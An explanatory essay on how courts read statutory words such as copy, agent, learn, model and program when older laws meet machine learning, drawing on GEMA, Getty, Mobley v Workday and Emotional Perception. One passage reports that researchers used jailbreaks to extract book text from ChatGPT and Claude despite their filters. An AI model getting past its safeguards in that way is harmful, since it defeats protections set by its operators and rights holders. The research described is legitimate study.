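# How courts read machine learning terms when applying older statutes

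## What engineers mean by these words, and how courts read statutes

Statutory interpretation means deciding what the words of an enacted law mean and whether they cover the facts of a case. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now have to do this for machine learning systems, which derive their behavior from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most of the statutes involved are older than the systems. The statutes refer to copies, products and personal data, while the engineers who give evidence talk about training, learning, memorization and models.

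GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in Munich. GEMA established that very simple prompts made ChatGPT print the complete lyrics of well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), a note by SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart. There are at least three ways to describe what happened.

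One view is that the system learned the song. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports a similar defense from OpenAI, that its models stored no specific training data and only reflected what they had learned from the dataset as a whole. If that is right, only the lyrics a model outputs can infringe copyright. The model itself does not, just as a person does not infringe by knowing a song by heart.

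Another view is that the model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that, under American law, making the model is then an infringement in itself, and so is each download of it, even if nobody ever asks for the song. The company could still plead fair use, an American defense that courts decide by weighing four statutory factors. Lemley is a law professor who previously represented AI companies in some of these suits, and Cooper is a computer scientist.

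To a general reader, "it memorized the song" sounds like a person knowing a song by heart, but to an engineer it describes what the model contains, which is much closer to a copy. The Munich court treated memorization as copying. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that tracks such cases, lists the judgment as under appeal.

### Training, learning and parameters

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, called parameters or weights, by repeated small corrections so that its outputs fit a set of examples better. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single parameter, which starts at 1. The first example is a trip of 2 kilometers that cost 6 euros. The model predicts 2 euros, which is 4 too low. The training program raises the parameter by a tenth of the error times the distance, 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8. Now the model predicts 3.6 euros, the error is 2.4,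 and the next correction is 0.48. After ten corrections the parameter is 2.99.

A commercial model has billions of parameters and a more complex rule for correcting them, but it goes through the same loop. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave much the same account in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English High Court case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. She wrote that the weights start as random values and change step by step to meet a criterion that engineers specify. Engineers also call this change in the parameters "learning". Lemley and Cooper find the word useful but warn against taking it too literally, since a language model is not a human brain.

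The finished taxi model is a very small file containing only the number 2.99 and an instruction to multiply. The file doesn't store the example trip, and nobody could tell from 2.99 whether that trip was 2 kilometers for 6 euros or 10 kilometers for 30. Yet the model can price trips that were not among its examples, which engineers call generalization. For a 5-kilometer trip, it gives a price of just under 15 euros.

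Real model files are larger but no easier to read. In an ordinary text file, one can point to the 1s and 0s that make up the text. In a model file, even the people who built the model generally can't do this. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the company that makes Stable Diffusion, who said in 2022 that it had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That comes to one or two bytes per image, less than it usually takes to record the color of a single dot. The file is too small to hold all the images, but it is large enough to hold some of them.

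### Memorization and extraction

If the taxi examples also include a flat airport fare of 40 euros for 7 kilometers, no single price per kilometer fits both that trip and the others. A bigger model can fit them all by using spare parameters to return 40 for the airport trip while still calculating the other fares by distance. This is memorization, which means retaining specific training material, beyond general patterns, so that the model can produce it again. Memorization requires enough parameters to store that material. *Too Big to Think* (2025) tested tiny language models on capital cities, which also follow no general rule. A model with 1,930 parameters got 8.2 percent of them right, and one with 6,220 got them all right.

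A language model gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. After "The dog barked at the", it may rate "cat" above "moon", and several continuations remain plausible. When the model has memorized a text, one continuation is far more probable than the others at step after step. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, produced nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from only a snippet of its opening, with a 99.2 percent match. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced a fluent imitation with the right character names but no close reproduction of the text. Whether "the model memorized the books" therefore has no general answer, because memorization varies from book to book and from model to model.

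Extraction means getting memorized material out of a model by prompting it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Some memorized text never comes out, so a failed attempt to extract a text is only weak evidence that the model didn't memorize it. A successful attempt can also mislead, because a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

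*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares text from the training data with similar text that the model cannot have seen. With passages of ten tokens, the open model OLMo 2 completed unseen Wikipedia text about a quarter as often as text from its training data, so predictable English, rather than memorization, accounts for about a quarter of the matches with training text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, before they call it extraction.

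Even engineers disagree about what "memorized" means. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes several competing definitions, a prominent one being that a model outputs its training text word for word. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead measure the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond the general pattern, and they estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They studied models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Lemley and Cooper caution against applying the figure to commercial models. A lawyer who hears an expert say "memorized" should ask which definition the expert is using and how the memorization was measured.

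### The model and the product around it

ChatGPT is a product rather than a model in this sense. It combines a model with software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, reworks the user's prompt and filters the answer. A filter can keep a lyric off the screen while the lyric stays in the parameters, but filters can also fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got book text out of four commercial systems despite their filters. They needed jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a system's safeguards, for ChatGPT and Claude but not for Gemini and Grok.

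A claim about "the AI" may be about the model file or about a service that runs it, such as a chatbot. A statute can treat the two differently, and the company that distributes the file may not be the one that runs the service.

### How judges read a statute

Judges start with the text. They give words their ordinary meaning, which is what the words convey to a competent general reader, unless the statute defines them or uses them in a trade's special sense. They also read the words in context. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) gives the example of a federal statute that defined an "autodialer" as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers using a number generator. The Supreme Court held that the generator requirement applies to both verbs, so a device that only stores a list of customers' numbers is outside the definition. Judges also ask what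 problem the legislature set out to solve, and they follow earlier rulings on the same words, which stand until a higher court or the legislature changes them.

Judges disagree about how much a statute's purpose should count when its text seems clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) distinguishes textualists, who ask what a reasonable speaker of English would mean by the disputed words, from purposivists, who ask what a reasonable legislator was trying to achieve.

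In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), the Supreme Court justices split between the two approaches in reading one phrase. A statute on the education of disabled children let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs" to parents who won their case, and the parents in *Murphy* also wanted the fees of an expert who had helped them. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, rejected the claim because the text refers to attorneys and contains no hint of experts. Justice Breyer, dissenting, conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but relied on what Congress had said while passing the bill and on the statute's aim of securing a good education for these children.

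Few judges are strictly textualist or strictly purposivist. Justice Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", then wrote in a 2022 dissent that she had apparently been wrong. Purposivists today begin with the text, and most textualists consider the problem the statute was meant to address.

Even a strict textualist has reason to look beyond the definitions in the US Copyright Act, because they do not fit together. The Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", and it defines a work as fixed when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper observe that, read literally, these definitions mean no pirated copy is a copy. Courts have ignored the problem.

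The two labels are American, but European courts use the same materials. In *Getty*, the judge held that an "article" in the British copyright statute could be something intangible, such as a model. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* traces the holding to related terms in the statute and to earlier British and EU cases. Hogan Lovells reports that the Munich court read "reproduction" broadly because EU directives call for a broad reading.

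### A word in the statute and a word in the evidence

Some statutes use the same words as engineers. California's wiretap law covers a person who, without consent, reads or tries to learn the contents of a message. The Copyright Act defines a "computer program" as a set of statements or instructions for use in a computer "to bring about a certain result". If someone argues that a chatbot company "learns" what its users type, or that a file of parameters is a "program", the court has to decide what the word means in the statute. Engineers' usage may be evidence of that meaning, though everyday usage and the rest of the statute may point to a different one.

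More often, the engineers' word does not appear in the provision. The American definition of a copy, for example, does not mention memorization. If a court hears that a model memorized a novel, it has to decide whether the underlying fact makes the model a "copy". Under other laws, the question may be whether it makes the model "personal data" or a defective "product". The court can use the engineers' word to find out what happened inside the machine, but the word does not change the legal meaning of "copy".

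The *Getty* judgment interprets the statutory terms "article" and "infringing copy" under one heading and addresses "the factual questions" under another. The facts were hardly in dispute, since Getty Images did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. As quoted in IRIS, a European legal newsletter, the judge found that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The judge used "learnt" to describe a machine, not to interpret the statute, so the case is not authority for the proposition that learning is lawful.

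Elsewhere in the same judgment, the judge attributed the Getty watermarks on images from early versions of the model to memorization, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. The watermarks were part of the trade mark claim, where the question was what users saw. An engineer may find memorization hard to reconcile with a model that stores nothing, but nobody had asked the judge to find storage on the copyright claim.

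The two kinds of question also call for different proof. Dictionaries, neighboring provisions and earlier cases bear on what a statute means, and an appeal court will usually decide that afresh. Experts and experiments bear on what a model does, and appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a trial court's findings about that. The dispute over a paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, is about what models do, not what the Copyright Act means. By the paper's main measure, which counts matches as short as five words, models reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper, who published the note on extraction after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about the paper, argues that this measure cannot separate memorized text from common phrases. Cooper, who helped develop rival measures and so has a stake in the dispute, accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are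 genuine.

Which facts are worth proving still depends on the statute. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a passage can count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B even when the chance of the model producing it on a given attempt is around one in 10^27. In practice, no one will ever see the model produce that passage. It matters if "copy" covers any work whose information is in the file, but not if the work has to come out with reasonable effort. A court cannot use better measurement to determine which of these the legislature meant.

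## Deciding whether a statutory word is ordinary or technical

A statutory word has its ordinary meaning unless someone gives a good reason to read it as a term of art, which is a word used in the special sense of a trade, a science or a branch of law. Courts have no official checklist for this, but their decisions support asking five questions in order:

1. Does the statute define the word?
2. Does the statute govern everyone, or a particular trade?
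3. Did the word have a settled sense in that trade when the legislature passed the statute?
4. Do the neighboring words come from the same trade?
5. Does the provision work better with the technical sense?

A clear definition ends the inquiry. The answers to the other questions are evidence, and they can conflict.

### Definition and audience

Many definitions rely on words that the statute leaves undefined. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, defines "exceeds authorized access", but the definition uses the word "access", which the Act doesn't define. A reader therefore can't determine from the definition alone whether "access" is ordinary or technical.

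*Unwin v Hanson* (1891) is the classic English case on whose understanding of a statutory word counts. The Highway Act 1835 let magistrates order the pruning or lopping of trees that kept sun and wind off a road, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether "lopping" included cutting off the top of a tree. The court held that it did not, because country people called that "topping" and used "lopping" for cutting side branches, though someone who had never managed trees might think the word covered both. Lord Esher explained that words in a statute about matters affecting everybody take their common meaning, while a word in a statute about a particular trade or business takes the meaning known to "everybody conversant with that trade".

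The Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The importers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) had brought in tomatoes from the West Indies in 1886, paid the duty under protest and sued the customs collector of the port of New York to recover it. They had some reason to hope for a trade meaning, because a tariff is a statute about trade. At the first trial, in 1889, Judge Lacombe of the circuit court stated the rule that a tariff word can be technical because merchants or scientists use it in a special sense, and that otherwise it is a word of common speech, which the judge interprets as a matter of law.

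There was little evidence that merchants used the words in a special sense. According to the Supreme Court, one witness understood the trade to use "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain the seeds. That could have helped the importers, since tomatoes contain seeds, but the same witness saw no change in the trade's usage since 1883 and claimed no special meaning for "fruit" or "vegetable". The other witness knew of no trade meaning that differed from the dictionaries. Justice Gray accepted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine. But the tariff classed tomatoes as food, and in "the common language of the people" they are vegetables, because people eat them with dinner and not for dessert.

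Lawyers often cite *Nix* as a case in which a word's ordinary meaning prevailed over its scientific one. The case also shows that a court will look for a trade meaning in a trade statute, and that the party relying on that meaning has to prove it.

### A settled sense in the trade

A year after *Nix*, in *Maddock v. Magone* (1894), the Supreme Court described what that proof requires. The trade's usage must have been definite, uniform and general when Congress passed the act. A usage confined to one locality or one firm does not count. (Whether meaning is fixed at that date for every purpose is a separate question, which matters most for new machines.)

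In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court read "working conditions" as a technical term. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women whose jobs demand equal skill, effort and responsibility under "similar working conditions". Corning paid the men who inspected glass at night more than the women who inspected it by day, and argued that working at night is a different working condition. Justice Marshall conceded that a layman might well think so, but the Court held that the term covers only physical surroundings and hazards, not the time of day.

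In Corning Glass Works v. Brennan, the Supreme Court gave "working conditions" its technical meaning because Congress had taken the phrase from job evaluation, a method personnel departments used to grade jobs for pay. Industry representatives had urged Congress to write the method's terms into the bill. In job evaluation, "working conditions" meant things like heat, fumes and the risk of injury, and Corning's own evaluation plans treated the working conditions of day and night inspection as equal. Most of the women who gained from the ruling had probably never heard of job evaluation, but the employers who had to pay them equally knew the method.

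### Neighboring words and a provision that works

The other words in the Equal Pay Act's list strengthened the technical reading, since "skill", "effort" and "responsibility" were also standard headings in job evaluation. The disputed words in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) also came in a list. The Communications Act of 1934 denies the Federal Communications Commission authority over the "charges", "classifications" and "practices" of telephone service within a state. The Commission wanted to impose its own rules on depreciation, the yearly cost a company records as its equipment wears out. State regulators use that cost to set telephone rates.

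The Supreme Court held that the three words are terms of art, to be read as the trade uses them, and that they include depreciation. To most people, a telephone company's charges are the amounts on the bill, and on that reading the Commission could have imposed its rules. The technical sense was wider than the ordinary one here but narrower in *Corning*, so a lawyer cannot assume that reading a word as technical will narrow a statute.

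"Access" raised the last of the five questions. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His password was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who uses authorized access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that he had not broken this law.

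Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, began with the word "so", which she read to mean by using the computer access just described. She then turned to "access", which had a well-established technical meaning in computing, namely entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. That meaning made the Act's two main offenses consistent. An outsider commits one by entering a system closed to outsiders, and an insider commits the other by entering a part closed to that insider. Both offenses depend on whether the system or part was open to the person who entered it, and for Van Buren it was. The government's reading would have made purpose decisive for insiders but irrelevant for outsiders.

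Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought ordinary English was enough. In his example, an employee who may pull the alarm if there is a fire is not entitled to pull it to delay a meeting. The majority's argument from "access" does not fully rebut this, because Thomas's point is about "entitled". *Van Buren* is good authority for considering a technical sense in a statute about technology, but the technical sense was only one of several arguments for the majority's reading.

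### Words with two technical senses

Lawfare's *Reading Laws in the Digital Age* argues that the justices in *Van Buren* really disagreed over whether to give authorized access a legal or a technical meaning. A lawyer may take authorization to mean permission, which an employee handbook can limit, while a system administrator may take it to mean the set of files an account can open. In the article's view, the majority's talk of plain meaning obscured this choice, although Barrett openly called "access" a technical term.

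Several words that matter in AI cases have one technical sense in law and another in computing:

| Word | In law | In computing |
|---|---|---|
| agent | a person who acts for another and under the other's control | a program that takes actions toward a goal, often with little supervision |
| discrimination | disadvantaging people because of a trait such as race or age | telling one class of inputs from another |
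| performance | in copyright, reciting, playing or showing a work | how well a system does on a test |

When a word has technical meanings in more than one field, a court that finds it technical must still decide which field's meaning the statute uses. An engineer can testify accurately about the computing meaning and still not help the court if the statute uses a different one.

When a statute doesn't define a word that has a long history in judge-made law (the common law), American courts presume that Congress meant the word in its common-law sense unless the statute indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court held this in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), a dispute over who counts as an "employee" under a pensions statute.

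### "Agent" in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. The companies all turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording.

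None of these laws defines "agent". They govern employers in every trade, and in 1964 "agent" had a settled legal meaning and no software meaning that Congress would have had in mind. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) therefore applies *Darden* and takes the meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law. An agency relationship has four elements: the principal (here the employer) agrees that the agent will act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the agent agrees or does the work.

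Control is the difficult element. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday looks more like an independent supplier. Chang replies that even an unused right to control is enough, and that employers can turn features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule them or cancel the contract. Some of these powers aren't enough to show agency. For example, a customer can cancel a contract with an electricity company, but that doesn't make the company the customer's agent. The power to configure the screening and overrule particular results is better evidence.

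In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the agency theory go forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that a seemingly neutral practice excludes a protected group more than others. Mobley alleged that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria by rote. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because the employer has not delegated any decision to it.

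Products that score applicants but leave the final choice to a recruiter fall between these cases. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the scores. That is sensible, but it makes the vendor's legal status depend on its customers' behavior, which can differ between employers. Applicants who sued Eightfold AI over such a product in January 2026 relied on credit-reporting laws instead of Title VII's agency wording.

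Even someone who has studied the case closely can confuse the two senses of "agent". Chang's essay ends with the claim that "the algorithm was always the agent", which is wrong in the legal sense because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent. In Mobley's theory, the agent is Workday, the company, and the software is relevant as evidence of what Workday does for employers. Whether Workday's marketing calls the software an "AI agent" makes no difference.

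California has since defined "agent" in its employment regulations of October 2025, which Chang quotes. The definition covers anyone who does part of an employer's traditional work on the employer's behalf, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. For claims under California law, the answer to the first of the five questions now largely determines what the word means.

In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe Lin's June 22, 2026 ruling on those claims, her latest on what being an agent entails. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed because the California Supreme Court had already held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

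Her other recent rulings are about age discrimination. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (July 7, 2026) reports that she refused Workday's request to appeal that point immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner. No appeals court has yet decided in *Mobley* whether a software vendor can be an agent.

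So far Lin has ruled on what the plaintiffs allege, not on what they have proved. Her *Mobley v. Workday* order of May 16, 2025 let Mobley notify other older applicants and invite them to join, but left Workday free to argue later that their situations were too different. More than 15,000 people joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday made that argument on November 10, 2026, and also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak, since most job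 applications end in rejection or silence. The argument about scoring is more serious. If Workday's software never scored an applicant, Workday did not act as anyone's agent in rejecting that person, under any meaning of "agent". Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Which meaning should be the default

The five questions often give no clear answer, and the best argument for then falling back on ordinary meaning is fair notice. People have to be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and few can hire an engineer to read a statute for them. Most legislators are not engineers either, and they voted for the words as they understood them. It is also risky to let a trade define the words of a law that restrains it. In machine learning, the trade may not even agree on a definition. Engineers use several for "memorized", and any one of them would have trouble meeting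 the *Maddock* standard of a uniform and general usage.

The best argument for defaulting to the technical meaning is accuracy. When a statute regulates a trade, the people who must obey it already use its words in the trade's sense, so an ordinary reading would mislead them. An ordinary reading can also defeat the statute's purpose. If "working conditions" had included the time of day, Corning could have defended unequal pay with a distinction its own pay system did not make.

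These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because notice matters most to the people who have to comply. A trade's meaning of a word gives them notice if the law binds only that trade, but not if it binds everyone. Copyright and wiretap laws bind everyone, so a party who wants a court to read a word in them as engineers do will probably need strong evidence from the statute itself.

Criminal penalties make notice more important, since a mistake can lead to prison. In *Van Buren* they supported the technical meaning, although the need for notice might seem to favor the ordinary one. Barrett wrote that the government's reading would "attach criminal penalties to a breathtaking amount" of everyday computer use, a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Under that reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company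 policy could be a criminal. The majority found no real doubt about the statute's meaning, so it did not invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve such doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It treated the consequences as a further sign that the government had misread the text.

When a statute imposes penalties, courts favor the narrower reading, whether that is the ordinary or the technical one. It is hard to justify using a technical meaning that widens a crime against an ordinary citizen, though less hard against a specialist. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal wage law as too vague, but it acknowledged that technical words can be certain enough when the people they apply to know what they mean.

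### "Learn" and "model"

California's wiretap law has banned trying to "learn" the contents of other people's messages since 1967. The law applies to everyone and doesn't define "learn". Computer scientists were already writing about machine learning in 1967, but it was a research topic, and the word had no settled technical meaning among people who handled messages. The neighboring words "reads", "contents" and "meaning" suggest that "learn" means finding out what a message says.

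The engineer's sense would also make the provision work badly. If learning meant adjusting a model's parameters, a person who tapped a telephone line and understood every word would not have "learned" anything. The law also carries criminal penalties, and it would be unfair to convict someone based on a meaning that few people knew in 1967. "Learn" is therefore an ordinary word here. The law can still apply to AI companies, since software might find out what a message means before anyone trains a model on it. The wiretap rulings deal with whether software can do that.

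"Model" can mean different things in different statutes. The US Copyright Act of 1976 includes "models" in its definition of pictorial, graphic and sculptural works, alongside maps, globes, charts, diagrams and technical drawings. The Act does not define the word, and it binds everyone. The other items in the list are all things people look at to see how something is shaped or arranged. A model airplane fits that list, but a file of parameters does not, even though engineers would call it a model.

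The European Union's AI Act of 2024 supports a technical reading of "model". It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as a kind of "AI model" but leaves the shorter term undefined, so its definitions only partly settle the meaning. However, the duties for these models fall on the companies that provide them, and by 2024 those companies used "model" to mean the parameters and the structure that computes with them. The Act also uses the separate term "AI system", and under its preamble a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. If "model" meant the whole product, it would be hard to distinguish the duties for models from the duties for systems.

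The technical sense is clearly right here, but it doesn't settle every case. When one company further trains another company's model, engineers may call the result a new model or a version of the old one. Whether the result counts as new can determine which company owes the duties.

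## Deciding whether an old word covers a new machine

In 1937, Congress taxed the "money remuneration" of railroad employees. The tax now applies to wages paid by electronic transfer, which came long after 1937, although nobody has amended the word "money". Judges explain this by distinguishing a word's meaning from the things it applies to. "Money" in the act means a medium of exchange, and that meaning can stay the same while people invent new media of exchange.

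### Fixed meanings and new things

In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the government wanted to tax stock options that railroads had given their employees as "money remuneration." The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that "money" excludes stock, since few people price goods in shares or buy groceries with them. Railroads in the 1930s also paid workers in food, lodging and tickets, which Congress did not try to tax, according to Justia's summary of the case. Justice Breyer, dissenting, suggested that employers might one day pay in Bitcoin. Under Justice Gorsuch's reading, Bitcoin could count as money, because what serves as a medium of exchange can change, and he gave electronic wages as an example.

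The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, but it exempts the "contracts of employment" of transport workers. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime under an agreement that called him an independent contractor, which a modern lawyer would not consider a contract of employment. In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court read the phrase as people understood it in 1925, when it had no specialized legal meaning and dictionaries treated "employment" as more or less a synonym for "work". Oliveira could therefore stay in court. The Court used the meaning at enactment because judges who gave old words new meanings would be amending statutes without Congress and disrupting the expectations of people who had relied on the law as it stood.

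In Oliveira's case, the word's meaning had changed, but people already worked as contractors in 1925. An electronic paycheck is a new thing covered by a word whose meaning has stayed the same. Machine learning produces both kinds of change. In *Mobley*, the software sense of "agent" is a new meaning, while the sale of screening software is a new thing to test against the old meaning.

A court that fixes a word's meaning as of when the statute was enacted must still decide how general that meaning is. "Coins and notes" and "a medium of exchange" would both pass as descriptions of how people used "money" in 1937, but only the second covers an electronic transfer.

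### The British "always speaking" doctrine

British judges say that a statute is "always speaking". The majority in the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2023) explained that courts read a statute in the light of later changes in technology, science, attitudes and law, even unforeseeable ones. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose show that its meaning was fixed when it was enacted.

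Under this doctrine, courts can extend even a word that Parliament has defined. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated the creation of embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to create embryos by cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that involves no fertilisation. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the Act covered these embryos too. It read the words about fertilisation as specifying when an embryo starts to count as one, not as part of the definition.

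British courts apply a test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a case about abortion. A court may apply old words to new facts if they are of the same kind as those the statute was written for, or if the statute has a clear purpose that it can achieve only by covering them. The court should hesitate if Parliament meant the statute to be restrictive, and hesitate much more if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". It may never fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done.

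News Corp failed this test when it argued that the digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* it sold between 2010 and 2016 were newspapers. The company wanted them to be exempt from value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales that British law has never charged on printed newspapers. A tribunal had found that the digital and print editions had the same or very similar content. But EU law had frozen the British exemption as it stood at the end of 1975. The majority held that a newspaper at that date was a printed object that the buyer could read without owning a separate device. It considered a digital edition to be a service, which made it different in kind from a printed newspaper.

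Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but saw no use for the doctrine in cases about technology. In his view, a word keeps its original meaning. A statute of 1487 called for a jury of "twelve sad men", and "sad" then meant sober, so it would be absurd to read it as "unhappy" today. The fact that a technology is new counts neither for nor against including it, and the court asks only whether it falls within the word's original meaning. Someone in 1972 who foresaw the tablet edition could well have called it a new form of newspaper. Leggatt decided the case on the rule that courts read VAT exemptions strictly and on the real differences between supplying paper and supplying data.

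Leggatt's account is more convincing because a list of the features all newspapers shared in 1975 can't show which of them were essential. In the early 1970s British printers set every newspaper in hot metal type and printed every one on paper, yet the majority accepted that a newspaper produced by computer is still a newspaper. Leggatt's distinction between meaning and application is also the one Gorsuch drew, so American and British judges can approach a new machine in much the same way, whatever they call the method.

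### Piano rolls

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court made the fixed meaning of "copy" too specific. Apollo sold player pianos and the perforated paper rolls that operated them. White-Smith, which owned the copyright in two songs, argued that Apollo's rolls were copies of them. Justice Day held that a copy of a musical work is a written or printed record of it "in intelligible notation". People could not read the holes as music, so he concluded that a roll was part of a machine and not a copy.

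Day recognized that this let the manufacturers use composers' work without paying, but left the remedy to Congress. Lower courts had ruled the same way since 1888, and Congress had revised the law without overturning those rulings. Justice Holmes concurred because of those precedents, but he thought that in principle anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow.

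In 1909, Congress gave composers a separate right over mechanical reproductions such as piano rolls, with a fixed royalty of two cents a roll, but it didn't make the rolls copies. The Copyright Act of 1976 went further by defining copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed".

That phrase gets most of the attention, but it would not have helped White-Smith, because piano rolls were already a known method in 1908. What the publisher needed was another part of the 1976 definition, which says that a person may perceive the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The Court had gone wrong over legibility, not over novelty. Drafters who want a statute to keep up with technology therefore have to do more than mention the future. They also have to remove whatever feature of the old technology a court might treat as essential. (The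 same definition now governs whether a model can be a copy.)

### A neural network as a "program for a computer"

Emotional Perception AI applied for a British patent on a system that recommends music and other files. The system trains an artificial neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, on pairs of files. The trained network uses measurable properties of a track, such as its tempo, to find others that people would describe in similar terms. The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes "programs for computers" from patents, though only "as such", and the British Patents Act 1977 has an equivalent provision. In 1973 a program was typically a list of commands that a person had written for a processor to carry out in order, whereas a neural network's weights are set by training.

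The lower rulings conflicted. In 2022, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application because he found only a computer program with no technical effect beyond running it. Sir Anthony Mann allowed the company's appeal in the High Court in 2023. According to *Emotional perception reaches the top*, by CMS, a law firm that represented two interveners, he distinguished the program that trains the network from the trained network, which applies its own weights without relying on instructions. The Office then told its examiners, in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)*, to stop objecting to neural networks on the ground that they are programs.

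The Court of Appeal reversed Mann in July 2024. Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information. He held that a neural network is "clearly a computer" (quoted in Kluwer Patent Blog's *An emotional roller coaster*, 2024) and that its weights are the program. The Office withdrew its new guidance, as the patent attorneys GJE note in *An end to an emotional journey*.

In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both the Court of Appeal's definition of "computer" and the company's. The company argued that a computer must have a central processing unit that executes a sequence of logical instructions. Engineers can build a neural network directly in hardware with no such unit, so under this definition it is not a computer and contains no program. The company argued that a network simulated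 on an ordinary computer should get the same treatment because it does the same thing in the same way.

The justices thought this definition too narrow because it would tie the Convention to the technology that prevails now and exclude both old analogue computers and the quantum computers now in development. But they found the Court of Appeal's definition too broad. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* lists their examples of devices that process information but don't perform computations, and that few people would call computers, including a basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox.

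The court then defined "program" in matching terms, as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow "to produce desired manipulations of data". A neural network is an abstract model that can run on many kinds of hardware, so it is not itself a machine. The hardware is the computer, and the network is a program because it determines what the hardware does with the data.

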